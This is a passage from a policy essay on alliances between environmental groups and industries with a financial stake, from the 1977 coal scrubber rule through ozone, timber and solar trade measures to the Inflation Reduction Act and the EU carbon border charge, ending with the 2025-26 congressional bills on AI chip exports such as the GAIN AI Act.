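| Western low-sulfur coal, scrubber | $51 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |

With only the limit in force, the utility buys western coal for $36. If the utility must also remove 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide, local coal becomes the cheapest legal choice at $45. Local miners keep their jobs, and the utility's customers pay 25 percent more.

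In this example the rule cuts a new plant's emissions from 1 pound to 0.5. But it didn't cover old plants, and many in the Midwest emitted four or five times what a new plant could. If the extra cost leads utilities to keep one of every nine old boilers they would have replaced, and that boiler still emits 5 pounds, the average for the nine goes back up to 1 pound. A scrubber that breaks down one day in nine while the plant keeps running would have the same effect. Crandall thought both problems were serious. He cited a 1979 study of the EPA's options, which found that stricter percentage requirements raised costs and emissions even if the scrubbers worked perfectly, because utilities replaced fewer old boilers.

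Smith, an EPA official, and Randle, a former one, replied in a private capacity that Ackerman and Hassler had attacked the wrong rule. The EPA had proposed 90 percent removal for all new plants in 1978, but its final rule of 1979 let plants that burned low-sulfur coal remove as little as 70 percent. These plants could then use dry scrubbing, a cheaper technology. The EPA forecast capital costs from 1983 to 2000 of $48 billion under the final rule, $82 billion under the 1978 proposal and $40 billion under the 1971 rule. It also expected the final rule to make 1995 emissions lower than under the 1971 rule, by 14 percent nationally and by 3 percent in the Midwest, where the 1978 proposal would have increased them.

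Environmentalists also argued that scrubbers are easier to police than coal purchases. A utility that has already paid for a scrubber has less to gain from turning it off, but one that has agreed to burn expensive clean coal saves money each time it substitutes cheaper coal. This argument is a good answer to the claim that environmentalists chose scrubbers only as a symbol. The forecasts were less certain, since American utilities were only beginning to build their first full-scale dry scrubbers.

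By then the coalition had divided over the details. While the EPA was drafting the 1979 rule, some of its staff favoured a limit of 0.55 pounds, which the dirtiest eastern coals could not have met even with scrubbers. Environmental groups welcomed this limit, but eastern coal producers joined the utilities in opposing it. Environmentalists later challenged the final rule in court as too lax, while the utilities challenged it as too strict. A federal appeals court upheld it in April 1981.

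### The boilers that stayed open

*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) compared old coal boilers that the 1977 law had exempted with boilers that had to comply, controlling for the boilers' characteristics and for state and federal sulfur rules. Exempt boilers ran for about 787 more hours a year, or roughly 33 days, and were 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive from one year to the next. Over 30 years, an extra 1.5 percent risk of closure each year would remove about 36 percent of a group of boilers.

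Legislators had expected the old plants to close on their own. In 1977 Senator Howard Baker predicted that most plants more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years, but over 40 percent of the coal boilers in use that year were still running in 2018. A coal plant's expected working life was about 30 years, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, yet by 2012 more than three-quarters of the country's coal capacity was older than that.

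Bialek and colleagues estimated that without the exemption, the boilers they studied would have emitted 1.6 million fewer tons of sulfur dioxide in 1998, out of 5.2 million. They put the damage from all the extra emissions that year at $65 billion, but described the calculation as rough. The effect was smaller in places with strict state rules.

These results support the main prediction in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*, but they measure the cost of exempting old plants, and eastern coal was not the only reason for the exemption. The 1970 law had already set separate standards for new plants, and the owners of old ones would have fought hard against any requirement to install scrubbers. The coalition made new plants more expensive, which made the exemption more valuable. Nobody has separated the coalition's effect from that of the exemption itself.

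### The acid rain fight and the market of 1990

In the early 1980s environmentalists wanted to reduce acid rain by cutting emissions from existing plants, and their former allies stood to lose most. A Senate bill would have taken 42 percent of its reductions from Pennsylvania, Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, which had been central to the 1977 coalition. A consulting firm estimated that the bill would cut future coal production in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois by 55 percent. A rival House bill tried to protect high-sulfur coal by requiring scrubbers at the 50 dirtiest plants, and to spread the cost through a tax on electricity in 48 states. Western legislators had little reason to vote for a tax that would pay for Midwestern scrubbers. The House bill failed in subcommittee in May 1984, and Crandall wrote that the odds were strongly against any acid rain law.

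Congress passed one six years later, by 89 votes to 11 in the Senate and 401 to 21 in the House. The 1990 amendments set a national cap on total sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants, including old ones. The government gave each plant allowances to emit one ton each. A plant that emitted more than its allowances covered had to buy extra ones, and a plant that emitted less could sell or save the remainder. Owners could choose how to cut their plants' emissions.

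*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) explains that this design made political bargaining less harmful because the cap fixed total emissions, so Congress could hand out free allowances wherever it needed support without increasing pollution. In 1977 Congress had rewarded eastern coal with a clause about how to reduce emissions, which affected how much the reductions cost and whether they happened, whereas most of the 1990 reward was allowances that plant owners could sell. High-sulfur coal did win provisions that encouraged the early use of scrubbers, and these may have raised costs. *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Joskow and Schmalensee) also finds obvious rent-seeking in how Congress divided the allowances, though the pattern was more complicated than simple models predict.

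Power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while coal-fired generation rose by 25 percent. By 2010 emissions were down to 5.1 million tons. Estimated cost savings compared with more prescriptive rules range from 15 to 90 percent. In the first phase, which began in 1995, 52 percent of the regulated units mainly switched to lower-sulfur coal or blended it in, and only about 10 percent installed scrubbers. The 1977 rule had been designed to discourage this kind of switching in new plants.

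About a third of the early reductions came from railroad deregulation in 1976 and 1980 rather than from trading. Deregulation had cut the average cost of shipping western coal to the Midwest by more than half by 1993. Later research put the programme's yearly benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion, against costs of at most $2 billion. More than 95 percent of those benefits came from people breathing fewer fine particles, which few people had expected to be the main benefit.

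The reductions lasted better than the market did. The 1990 law gave the EPA no power to tighten the cap as evidence about particles accumulated, so in 2005 the agency tried to tighten it through a separate rule. North Carolina, other states and several utilities sued, and in 2008 a court struck the rule down. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in a day. By 2012, after the EPA had restricted trading between states, an allowance sold for 56 cents.

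### Corn ethanol

In 1998, members of Congress from oil-producing states were attacking the federal subsidy for corn ethanol, then worth 5.4 cents per gallon of blended fuel. With the Kyoto climate agreement in the news since the previous December, the National Corn Growers Association and the Renewable Fuels Association celebrated Earth Day by promoting ethanol as a remedy for global warming. Dan Glickman, the secretary of agriculture, defended the subsidy on the same grounds. Yandle concluded that the appeal to global warming had saved the subsidy.

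That is more than his evidence shows, since legislators from corn-growing states had protected ethanol for twenty years before anyone mentioned Kyoto. His account also names no environmental organisation that campaigned for the subsidy. Yandle joked that the bootleggers had turned up dressed as Baptists, because the industry and sympathetic officials made the moral argument themselves.

Congress then went from subsidising ethanol to requiring it. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made fuel companies use 7.5 billion gallons of renewable fuel a year by 2012. The Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 raised the target to 36 billion gallons by 2022, of which corn ethanol could supply up to 15 billion. The 2007 act also required corn ethanol to produce at least 20 percent less greenhouse gas than petrol, counting the effects of changes in land use, but it again served the industry's interest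 by exempting plants already operating or under construction. Those plants could supply most of the corn ethanol the mandate called for.

The land-use effects soon became the main objection. When American farmers sell corn for fuel, food prices rise and farmers elsewhere clear forest or grassland to grow more, which releases carbon. In 2008 a team led by Timothy Searchinger estimated in the journal *Science* that corn ethanol would nearly double greenhouse emissions over 30 years compared with petrol, instead of cutting them by a fifth. In 2022 Tyler Lark and colleagues examined what American farmers had done since the mandate and estimated that it had raised corn prices by 30 percent and the area planted with corn by about 9 percent, and that the resulting ethanol was probably at least 24 percent worse for the climate than petrol. Researchers at the government's Argonne National Laboratory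 dispute the land-use figures and find corn ethanol considerably cleaner than petrol.

Some environmental groups had been hopeful about biofuels, mainly those made from grasses and crop waste. By 2010 the Natural Resources Defense Council was urging Congress to end the ethanol tax credit, arguing that it paid oil companies to do what the mandate already required. Al Gore said that year that supporting corn ethanol had been a mistake, and admitted he had been thinking of farmers in Tennessee and Iowa. Environmentalists now had industrial allies in livestock and food companies, which wanted cheaper corn. Congress let the tax credit expire at the end of 2011 but kept the mandate, and with that law in place corn growers had less need of an environmental argument.

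### The northern spotted owl

From the early 1990s, court decisions and federal rules closed millions of acres of public forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl, which lives in old trees there. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Yandle, reported in June 1992 that the limits had closed more than five million acres of federal timberland to loggers and driven lumber prices "through the roof".

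To comply with the rules, Weyerhaeuser, a timber company with large forests of its own, had restricted logging on 320,000 acres, about a sixteenth of the federal area. It could sell the rest of its timber at the higher price. The company earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, 81 percent more than a year earlier. It also employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own.

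The profit figure exaggerates the owl's contribution, because the first quarter of 1991 fell in a recession, when builders buy less lumber. The newspaper's account of the biologists suggests that Weyerhaeuser knew which discoveries would be profitable, but there's no sign that environmental groups bargained with the company or needed its help. They won mostly in court, under laws that Congress had already passed. A judge can apply the Endangered Species Act without a vote in Congress, so a group that sues has less use for an ally with influence there.

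Weyerhaeuser gained from the boundary between federal and private land, which environmentalists had not drawn for its benefit. Higher prices also gave owners of other forests a reason to cut more trees, so some of the logging moved elsewhere, like the pollution in Conconi's model. In 1994 the Northwest Forest Plan turned the emergency limits into permanent reserves. The owl has continued to decline, partly because the larger barred owl has moved into its territory. The decline is a reason to doubt that the reserves were enough, but it doesn't show that the owl would have been better off without them.

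The same thing could happen with AI. A strict safety rule that covered only some developers would benefit the others, whether or not anyone had lobbied to exclude them, so a company's profit from a rule is poor evidence that it helped write the rule.

### Whether there would have been a rule without the allies

Defenders of these alliances can reply that critics compare the law that passed with an ideal law that could not have passed. The 1977 coalition best supports this argument. Eastern coal interests had great influence in Congress, and together with the utilities they could defeat the environmentalists' first choice. After the partners split over acid rain, environmentalists got no new law for the rest of the 1980s.

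Without a new rule, however, the 1.2-pound limit already in force in 1977 would still have applied, so the 1979 rule should be compared with that limit. The EPA forecast that the 1979 rule would cut emissions in 1995 by another 3.4 million tons. If environmentalists could not have got that reduction any other way, the alliance achieved a lot.

The environmentalists might have got them by supporting a lower limit with optional scrubbers. Ackerman and Hassler thought this would have been cheaper and cleaner, but Smith and Randle pointed out that in the EPA's own modelling the two options cost almost the same and their emissions were within 200,000 tons of each other, less than the model's margin of error. If that is right, the environmentalists gave up little by joining the side more likely to win. The modelling didn't cover the later fight over acid rain controls, which the same eastern interests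 opposed. They would have fought those controls anyway, and nobody can say how much harder they fought because the 1977 law had kept their customers and old boilers in business.

Congress passed the 1990 law even though it hurt high-sulfur coal. But by then the president had promised action on acid rain, free allowances softened the losses, and the cost of shipping western coal by rail had fallen sharply. The environmentalists of 1977 had none of these advantages, so the later success doesn't prove that the earlier compromise was unnecessary.

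The mining union's lobbying, the phrase "locally available coal" and the committee report make a convincing case that eastern coal interests shaped the scrubber rule, and the engineering explains why the clause protected their market. But this kind of evidence can't show how Congress would have voted without the union. The three cases also come from a writer who was looking for examples of his theory, and all three concern rules that took effect. A fairer sample would include bills for which environmentalists refused an industrial ally, whether or not those bills passed.

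Documents written before the vote could provide better evidence. The defenders' argument would be hard to dispute if a coal-state senator had written to the bill's managers offering support only in return for the percentage requirement, and the managers' own count showed that they needed the vote. If the count showed a comfortable majority without the coal states, the environmentalists would have made a concession for help they did not need.

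## Environmental trade measures and green industrial policy

Chip buyers and trade hawks want an advantage over foreigners, whereas eastern coal miners wanted protection from miners in Wyoming. The closest environmental parallels to the chip case are therefore laws that restrict foreign goods. Foreign governments can challenge these laws, retaliate, or adopt the same rule.

DeSombre (1995), in *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment*, examined 13 American laws that threaten import restrictions to make other countries adopt conservation measures. She found that these laws typically began with a fight between environmentalists and an industry over a domestic rule, and were not simply attempts by industry to shut out competitors. Once the industry had to follow a costly rule that did not apply to its foreign rivals, it joined the environmentalists in asking Congress to restrict imports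 from rivals that did not follow it.

The United States regulated its own shrimpers before it restricted shrimp imports. In the late 1980s the government told American shrimpers to fit their nets with escape hatches for sea turtles. Shrimpers hated the devices, and in July 1989 some blockaded Texas ports in protest. That November Congress barred shrimp from countries that did not protect turtles comparably.

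An ally of this kind has already accepted the limit that the moral group cares about, and it gains only by removing a disadvantage. Most supporters of chip controls differ because no federal safety rule yet burdens American AI developers more than Chinese ones. DeSombre's 13 laws were all in force, so they don't show how often a regulated industry chose instead to spend its money on repealing the domestic rule.

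### Tuna and dolphins

In the eastern Pacific, yellowfin tuna often swim beneath dolphins, so fishing crews chased the dolphins and closed a net around both. In 1986 this killed an estimated 133,000 dolphins, according to Down To Earth's *The US policy to restrict tuna imports hampers free trade*. The Marine Mammal Protection Act limited the killing by American boats and barred tuna from countries whose fleets killed dolphins at a much higher rate. The government was slow to use the ban. After Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued, federal judges ordered embargoes in 1990 and 1991 that covered Mexico and other countries.

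Mexico challenged the American embargo on its tuna under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed most world trade before the World Trade Organization (WTO). GATT's *United States* (1991), the panel report on the case, records the arguments. The American fleet could kill up to 20,500 dolphins a year, a limit it knew in advance. A foreign fleet's average kill per net could not exceed 1.25 times the American average for the same season, so Mexico learned its limit only after the season had closed. Mexico said that only four American vessels still fished in the eastern tropical Pacific, because the others had moved to waters where tuna and dolphins don't swim together.

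Mexico accused Congress of tightening the rules only after the American boats had left. The United States replied that most of the boats were still there then, and that its rules were easier on foreigners, who had a 25 percent margin and no absolute cap. Venezuela, which was also under embargo, called a related labelling law "a blatantly discriminatory measure protecting the United States tuna industry".

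The panel ruled against the embargo without deciding whether anyone had a protectionist motive. It objected that the United States was using trade to impose its conservation policy outside its own jurisdiction, and had not shown that it had exhausted the alternatives, such as a negotiated agreement. It added that a ban based on a limit nobody could know in advance could not be considered necessary to protect dolphins. The clause that tied the limit for foreign boats to American results therefore both supported the charge of protectionism and weakened the conservation defence. The panel upheld the "Dolphin Safe" label, which set the same conditions for every country's boats in the area and left the choice to shoppers.

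The ruling had little immediate effect. Mexico did not press for enforcement because it didn't want to endanger the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), according to Animal People's *GATT panel says U.S. can't protect dolphins* (1994). *Dolphins and Tuna* (Charnovitz, 1994) analyses a second panel's ruling against the embargo in May 1994. The United States ignored this ruling as well, and introduced a wider ban on schedule in June.

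Diplomacy did more to protect the dolphins. In 1992 nine governments, including Mexico, Venezuela and the United States, agreed to reduce dolphin deaths, which fell below 4,000 the next year. The embargo may have helped persuade the fishing countries to negotiate. In 1997 Congress offered to lift the embargo for countries that joined the international programme. Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund supported the change, but Earth Island Institute opposed it because it would also have loosened the requirements for the dolphin-safe label.

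A country can revise a trade measure after a defeat like this and have it upheld. When Asian countries challenged the US shrimp law, the WTO's appeal judges ruled against the United States in 1998, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others. The United States then let other countries protect turtles by different but equally effective methods and offered to negotiate with all of them, and the judges accepted the revised rules in 2001. In a law review comment, Owen suggested that the 1998 decision might show how to design a tuna embargo that could survive a challenge.

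### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American capacity to make CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company resisted regulation for a decade and then began to support it.

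Because of American limits on CFC aerosols in the 1970s, American producers had lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market, while European producers went on selling. The lost sales left DuPont with too much capacity, and prices stayed flat for more than ten years. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. In 1985 British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and strict American rules began to look inevitable. DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986.

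DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, disputes the common assumption that DuPont had a substitute for CFCs ready and wanted a law to help sell it. DuPont had found candidate chemicals in the 1970s, but it stopped the research around 1980 and resumed it only in 1986, when a treaty was already under negotiation. If she is right, the threat of regulation turned DuPont into an ally. Falkner (2005) puts more weight on the companies, arguing that they help make international rules because they control which technologies exist.

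In return for its support, DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to make the change, while American environmental groups wanted CFCs gone within ten. The treaty required rich countries only to halve their use by 1999. But it also allowed two-thirds of the members to tighten the schedule for everyone without a new ratification, and by 1992 the members had agreed to a complete phase-out by 1996.

In 1990 the environmental groups also persuaded Congress to tax the windfall profits that DuPont and other producers made as CFCs grew scarce, and to limit HCFCs, less harmful substitutes that DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or stopped cleaning them. DuPont had already committed to giving up CFCs, so it could not easily punish its former allies by reversing that decision.

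Members of the Montreal Protocol could not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members. This gave countries that made no CFCs a strong reason to join, since membership guaranteed their supply. The trade ban did not persuade China and India, which could make their own. They joined after the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to cover developing countries' costs, and by early 1999 rich countries had contributed more than $847 million. Trade restrictions alone had not been enough to bring in China, which can also design and make some of its own chips.

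Payment also caused problems. In 1996 China asked the fund to pay for converting a plant that made halons, another ozone-destroying chemical, while it was building new halon plants. The fund's committee stopped paying for such projects. Smugglers also moved cheap CFCs into rich countries, and by industry estimates up to 20 percent of the CFCs in use came from the black market. DeSombre thought the smuggling was tolerable because it resulted from two things that had made the treaty work, the taxes and the longer deadlines for poor countries.

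Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which has outlasted seven American presidencies. In 2016 the members extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, replacements for CFCs that warm the climate. American chemical companies had newer products to sell and again sided with environmental groups. Congress passed a law to phase down hydrofluorocarbons in December 2020, under Donald Trump, and the Senate ratified the treaty change in 2022, under Joe Biden. Maxwell and Briscoe warned against expecting similar results elsewhere. A handful of companies made CFCs, and the chemicals were a small part of a refrigerator's price, so few customers had reason to oppose the restrictions.

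### Illegal timber

In 2008 the United States became the first country to ban imports of illegally logged wood. Congress did this by amending the Lacey Act, an old wildlife law, in that year's farm bill, which it passed over President George W. Bush's veto.

The commercial motive was public. The Sierra Club and Greenpeace supported the amendment alongside the American Forest & Paper Association and the Hardwood Federation. Wilmeth (2008) explained in *Illegal Timber Trade Targeted by New Law* that American timber companies hoped to protect their market share from cheap illegal wood. von Bismarck (2007), who ran the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, told a House subcommittee that the coalition also included unions. Sobeck (2007), testifying for the Bush administration at the same hearing, said the change would protect forests overseas and American forest businesses.

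The amendment relies on the exporting country's own laws. If Indonesia prohibits logging in a national park, American importers may not buy wood from that park. This avoids the main objection to the tuna embargo because the United States isn't imposing its own standard, and an exporting government would look odd defending wood that was illegal under its own law.

*The impacts of the Lacey Act Amendment of 2008* (Prestemon, 2014) measured the law's effect with monthly import data up to June 2013. If the law kept out illegal wood, supply should fall and prices should rise. The paper found both, with changes of more than 10 percent, for tropical lumber from Bolivia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Peru, and the same pattern for hardwood plywood from Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia. The changes were smaller for plywood from China, Ecuador and Taiwan, and some were not statistically significant.

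The weak result for China matters because about two-thirds of the illegal wood entering the United States came from there. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Lacey Act's Effectiveness in Reducing Illegal Wood Imports* (2015) modelled how wood moved through China and estimated that American imports of illegal wood had fallen by 32 to 44 percent since the amendment. Most of China's share of that decline came from a change in its own suppliers, as high-risk countries provided 80 percent of its imported logs and sawn wood in 2007 and 45 percent in 2013. The American law was at most one reason for this change. Illegal wood worth about $2.8 billion still reached the United States in 2013.

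The evidence is mixed. *The Effects of the 2008 Lacey Act Amendment on International Trade* compared affected countries with control groups built from other countries' trade and found few significant differences. The housing crash began before the law took effect, which makes every such estimate uncertain. In *Timber trade and legality*, Zhang also raised the possibility that such laws push illegal wood towards countries that don't check for it. The European Union and Australia have since passed their own versions, which leaves fewer of those countries.

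American companies seem to have gained only a little. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that imports' share of the hardwood plywood Americans used fell from 69 percent in 2007 to 62 percent in 2011. Imports' share of lumber and paper also fell, but those declines had started before the amendment.

The alliance held when enforcement became unpopular. After federal agents raided the guitar maker Gibson over imported wood, part of the industry asked Congress to narrow the Lacey Act. Wood Floor Business' *Federal Enforcement Leads to Backlash Over Lacey Act* describes how the Hardwood Federation and the American Forest & Paper Association defended the law together with the Environmental Investigation Agency. The two trade groups benefited from the law only if agents kept stopping illegal wood, so they had a reason to stay in the alliance.

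### The split over NAFTA

NAFTA removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Environmental groups worried that factories would move to Mexico to escape American pollution rules. The tuna ruling added to their alarm because it suggested trade law could override laws they had spent years winning.

Environmental groups split over NAFTA in 1993. The National Wildlife Federation, the World Wildlife Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Environmental Defense Fund backed the agreement after President Clinton negotiated an environmental side agreement with Canada and Mexico. The Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace opposed it alongside the AFL-CIO, whose main concern was jobs. Some nationalist conservatives, including Pat Buchanan, also opposed it. The House approved NAFTA by 234 votes to 200.

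The groups that supported NAFTA got a commission in Montreal that investigates citizens' complaints and publishes its findings, but cannot make a government enforce its own environmental laws. Governments could bring a case that ended in penalties, but in 26 years none did. The groups that opposed NAFTA got nothing directly, though their threat to defeat it probably helped the supporters win the side agreement. It is hard to say which side chose better. If all the groups had opposed NAFTA, 17 House members would still have had to change their votes to defeat it. If all had supported it early, Clinton would have had less reason to bargain.

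The alliance between unions and environmental groups ended when they wanted different things. In 2019 House Democrats renegotiated parts of NAFTA's replacement, and the changes included a fast procedure for enforcing workers' rights at individual Mexican factories. The AFL-CIO endorsed the new agreement. The Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had taken opposite sides on NAFTA in 1993, both opposed it, mainly because it did not mention climate change. A union can accept a deal once it protects jobs, and has no obligation to hold out for its environmental partners' demands.

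### Solar panels

American solar manufacturers wanted panels to cost more, which made them worse partners for climate groups than they seemed. In 2011 SolarWorld, the American arm of a German company, led a petition against cheap Chinese panels, and the U.S. government imposed duties the next year. In 2017 Suniva, a bankrupt manufacturer with a Chinese majority owner, asked for protection against imports from all countries. President Trump responded in January 2018 with a 30 percent tariff that was to fall by five percentage points a year.

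Installers employed far more people than panel factories, and most installers opposed the tariffs. Their trade association later estimated that the 2018 tariff would leave the industry with 62,000 fewer jobs by 2021. The association had a stake in the outcome, but its conclusion that the tariff would reduce jobs is hard to dispute, since more expensive panels mean fewer installations. Climate groups mostly sided with the installers. The case for the tariffs also rested on human rights. Investigators linked much of the world's polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, to forced labour in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, and in 2021 Congress barred imports of goods made there unless importers could prove that no forced labour was involved.

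President Biden had both groups in his coalition. In 2022 he extended the 2018 tariff for four years but exempted the two-sided panels that large solar farms use. That June he also suspended possible new duties on panels from Southeast Asia for two years, and in 2023 he vetoed Congress's attempt to end the suspension. The 2018 tariff expired in February 2026, but by then the government had imposed heavier duties on solar imports from four Southeast Asian countries, above 3,500 percent for some Cambodian producers. The protection lasted through three changes of president and became stricter, and it never depended on whether Americans installed more solar power.

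### The Inflation Reduction Act

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was an attempt to hold such a coalition together with money. It gave tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and factories, with conditions meant to benefit American industry. A wind or solar farm got a credit about a tenth larger if it used enough American steel and components. A car buyer could get $7,500 only if the car was assembled in North America and its battery met rules about where its parts and minerals came from.

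Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, insisted on strict battery rules. The bill passed the Senate by one vote, so his support was plainly necessary, unlike the coal-state support of 1977. The rules kept many cars from qualifying for the credit, and the number of eligible models fell from 43 to 19 when restrictions on Chinese battery parts took effect in January 2024. Allies such as South Korea and the European Union protested, and the Treasury eased the pressure by letting leased cars qualify for a separate credit without the same conditions. In March 2023 the US Trade Representative signed a minerals agreement with Japan so that Japanese materials would count toward the battery requirements.

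Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act expected the factories it subsidized to protect it from repeal. Most of the new investment went to districts with Republican representatives, and 21 House Republicans asked their leaders in March 2025 to keep the act's energy tax credits. Nearly all of them then voted for the law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, which repealed or shortened many of the credits.

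By late 2026 the credits for buying electric cars and for putting solar panels on homes had ended. Wind and solar farms that had not begun construction by 4 July 2026 could claim the electricity credit only if they were running by the end of 2027. Congress kept the credit for American factories that make solar and battery parts but set an earlier end date for wind parts. It also kept the bonus for American components, for projects that still qualified, and added stricter rules against Chinese suppliers and owners. The industrial provisions thus survived better than most of the climate programme they had helped to pass.

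The law probably would not have passed without the industrial conditions, and three years of subsidies are probably better than none. But the prediction that industrial beneficiaries would preserve the climate provisions still failed, since car makers and solar companies lobbied for them and lost.

### The European carbon border charge

European factories must hold allowances for the carbon dioxide they emit, and companies long argued that this would drive production abroad. The European Union's border charge, adopted in 2023, makes importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity pay a similar price. Once the system is fully in force, the charge per tonne of product will be roughly

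charge = e × (P − F)

where e is the carbon dioxide released in making the tonne, P is the European carbon price and F is the price the producer has already paid at home. Suppose that P is €80 and F is €10. A tonne of steel that released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide would owe €140, and a cleaner tonne that released half a tonne would owe €35. If the exporting country raised its own carbon price to €80, neither would owe anything, and that country's treasury would keep the money.

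The EU's carbon price and border charge together come close to the combination of tax and tariff that removes leakage in Conconi's model. European steelmakers wanted the border charge but also wanted to keep the free allowances that had shielded them from the carbon price. The compromise phases out those allowances between 2026 and 2034 while it phases in the border charge, so European producers cannot keep the full benefit of both.

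India and China have called the charge protectionist, and Russia began a WTO case against it in 2025. Yandle raised a similar suspicion in 1999, calling the European Union a bootlegger for wanting to limit trading in carbon credits under the Kyoto climate treaty. Such trading would have made compliance cheaper for the United States. But some trading partners have responded to the charge by pricing carbon themselves. Partly because of the charge, Turkey passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for a carbon market.

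The charge survived the European Parliament's shift to the right in the 2024 elections, but in a reduced form. In October 2025 the European Union exempted importers of less than 50 tonnes a year, which removed about 90 percent of importers but only about 1 percent of the emissions covered. Goods that have arrived since 1 January 2026 are subject to the charge, but the amended rules postponed the sale of certificates to February 2027, so importers had not yet paid it by late 2026.

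### Four differences between the cases

NAFTA was a fight over a treaty, not a restriction that an ally profited from, so the table leaves it out.

| Measure | Did the ally's gain depend on the environmental result? | Could other countries join? | Could officials adjust it? | Did it survive a change of government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna embargo | Partly | At first only by meeting a moving American limit | Hardly, until Congress changed the law in 1997 | Yes, but Congress then eased it |
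| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes, with financial help | Yes, by a two-thirds vote | Yes |
| Lacey Act amendment | Mostly | Yes, by exporting legal wood or copying the law | Partly, by extending paperwork to more products | Yes |
| Solar tariffs | No | No | Yes, by the president and the Commerce Department | Yes, and they grew |
| Inflation Reduction Act conditions | Partly | A few allies, for minerals | Yes, by the Treasury | Yes, though many of the credits did not |
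| EU border charge | Yes, once free allowances end | Yes, by pricing carbon | Yes, by new legislation | Yes, with a narrower scope |

An environmental trade measure can last without achieving its environmental purpose. The solar tariffs survived under presidents of both parties although they made solar power more expensive. This is consistent with Yandle's claim that supporters with a financial stake make a rule durable, but the part that lasts is the part they profit from. DuPont could not sell its expensive substitutes unless governments removed CFCs, so the same clause protected the ozone layer and made the substitutes profitable. The Inflation Reduction Act put profit and environmental protection in separate clauses, so Congress could keep the profitable ones and cut the protective ones.

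A chip bill that gives American buyers priority over Chinese ones is closer to the second arrangement, since the buyers gain whether or not anybody builds AI more carefully. A safety group could ask its ally to tie that priority to safety, for example by limiting it to buyers that meet a safety standard. An ally that refuses has shown that it would keep the priority and give up the safety condition.

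Foreign reactions depended most on whether countries could join. Mexico could not plan to meet the tuna limit, whereas a steel exporter can calculate how much a carbon price at home would save. China's joining the ozone treaty still required money, and few American coalitions built on rivalry with China would vote for such funding.

Six measures are too few to separate the effect of these four features from that of other factors. The Montreal Protocol did well on all four, but it also covered a chemical that a few companies made and customers could replace cheaply.

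## Chip export bills in Congress, 2025 and 2026

Largely the same supporters pushed for chip export bills in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 they got the GAIN AI Act through the Senate, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill. In 2026 they backed three other bills, and by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include all three in the next defence bill. None of the environmental cases allows such a close comparison. But a scandal at Nvidia, the main opponent, broke out during the second attempt, so the coalition's actions were not the only difference between the two years.

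### First option for American buyers

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment in September 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025). To get a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China or another "country of concern", a seller would have had to certify that Americans had a right of first refusal. The seller would have had to publish the price and quantity of the planned sale, wait at least 15 business days, and give preference to any American willing to buy all or part of the order on the same terms.

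Suppose a chipmaker agrees to sell 10,000 chips to a Chinese company. During the three-week wait, an American cloud company asks for 8,000, a start-up for 1,500 and a university for 500. The act directed the Commerce Department to let buyers combine small requests, so the three together take the whole order. If American buyers ask for only 4,000, the Chinese company may still get the other 6,000.

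A foreign buyer would get the chips only if the seller could also certify that it had no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one, did not expect the sale to create one, and was not giving foreigners better terms. A seller with a waiting list could therefore not export them. The act would have worked almost like a ban during a shortage but stopped very little during a glut. This is an odd arrangement for someone worried about dangerous AI systems, because the controls would be weakest when computing power was most plentiful. The text also stated that the government should refuse licences for the most powerful chips, but only as a non-binding "sense of Congress".

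The two sides argued mainly about whether chips were scarce. Nvidia maintained that selling China its H20, a weaker chip it had designed to fit under the export limits, did not reduce the supply for American customers. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that buyers were waiting for every chip Nvidia's manufacturer could make, so any sale to China left fewer for other customers. The analyst Paul Triolo thought the long waits might simply be normal for advanced chips. In their letter for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Brad Carson and Oren Cass wrote that if chips weren't scarce, Nvidia could fill every American order and then sell to China as before. They were mostly right, though they overlooked the harm from showing competitors the terms of each sale.

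Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that the act was a poor way to keep the United States ahead in AI. It recommended clean energy for data centres, making the country attractive to AI engineers, and promoting innovation. None of these measures would reduce the computing power available to a careless developer, though GAIN would also have done little about careless American developers.

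### An exemption for cloud companies

The September text required a licence to export advanced chips to any country outside three official groups of allies and partners. An American cloud company building a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, for example, would have needed a licence even if it kept control of the chips.

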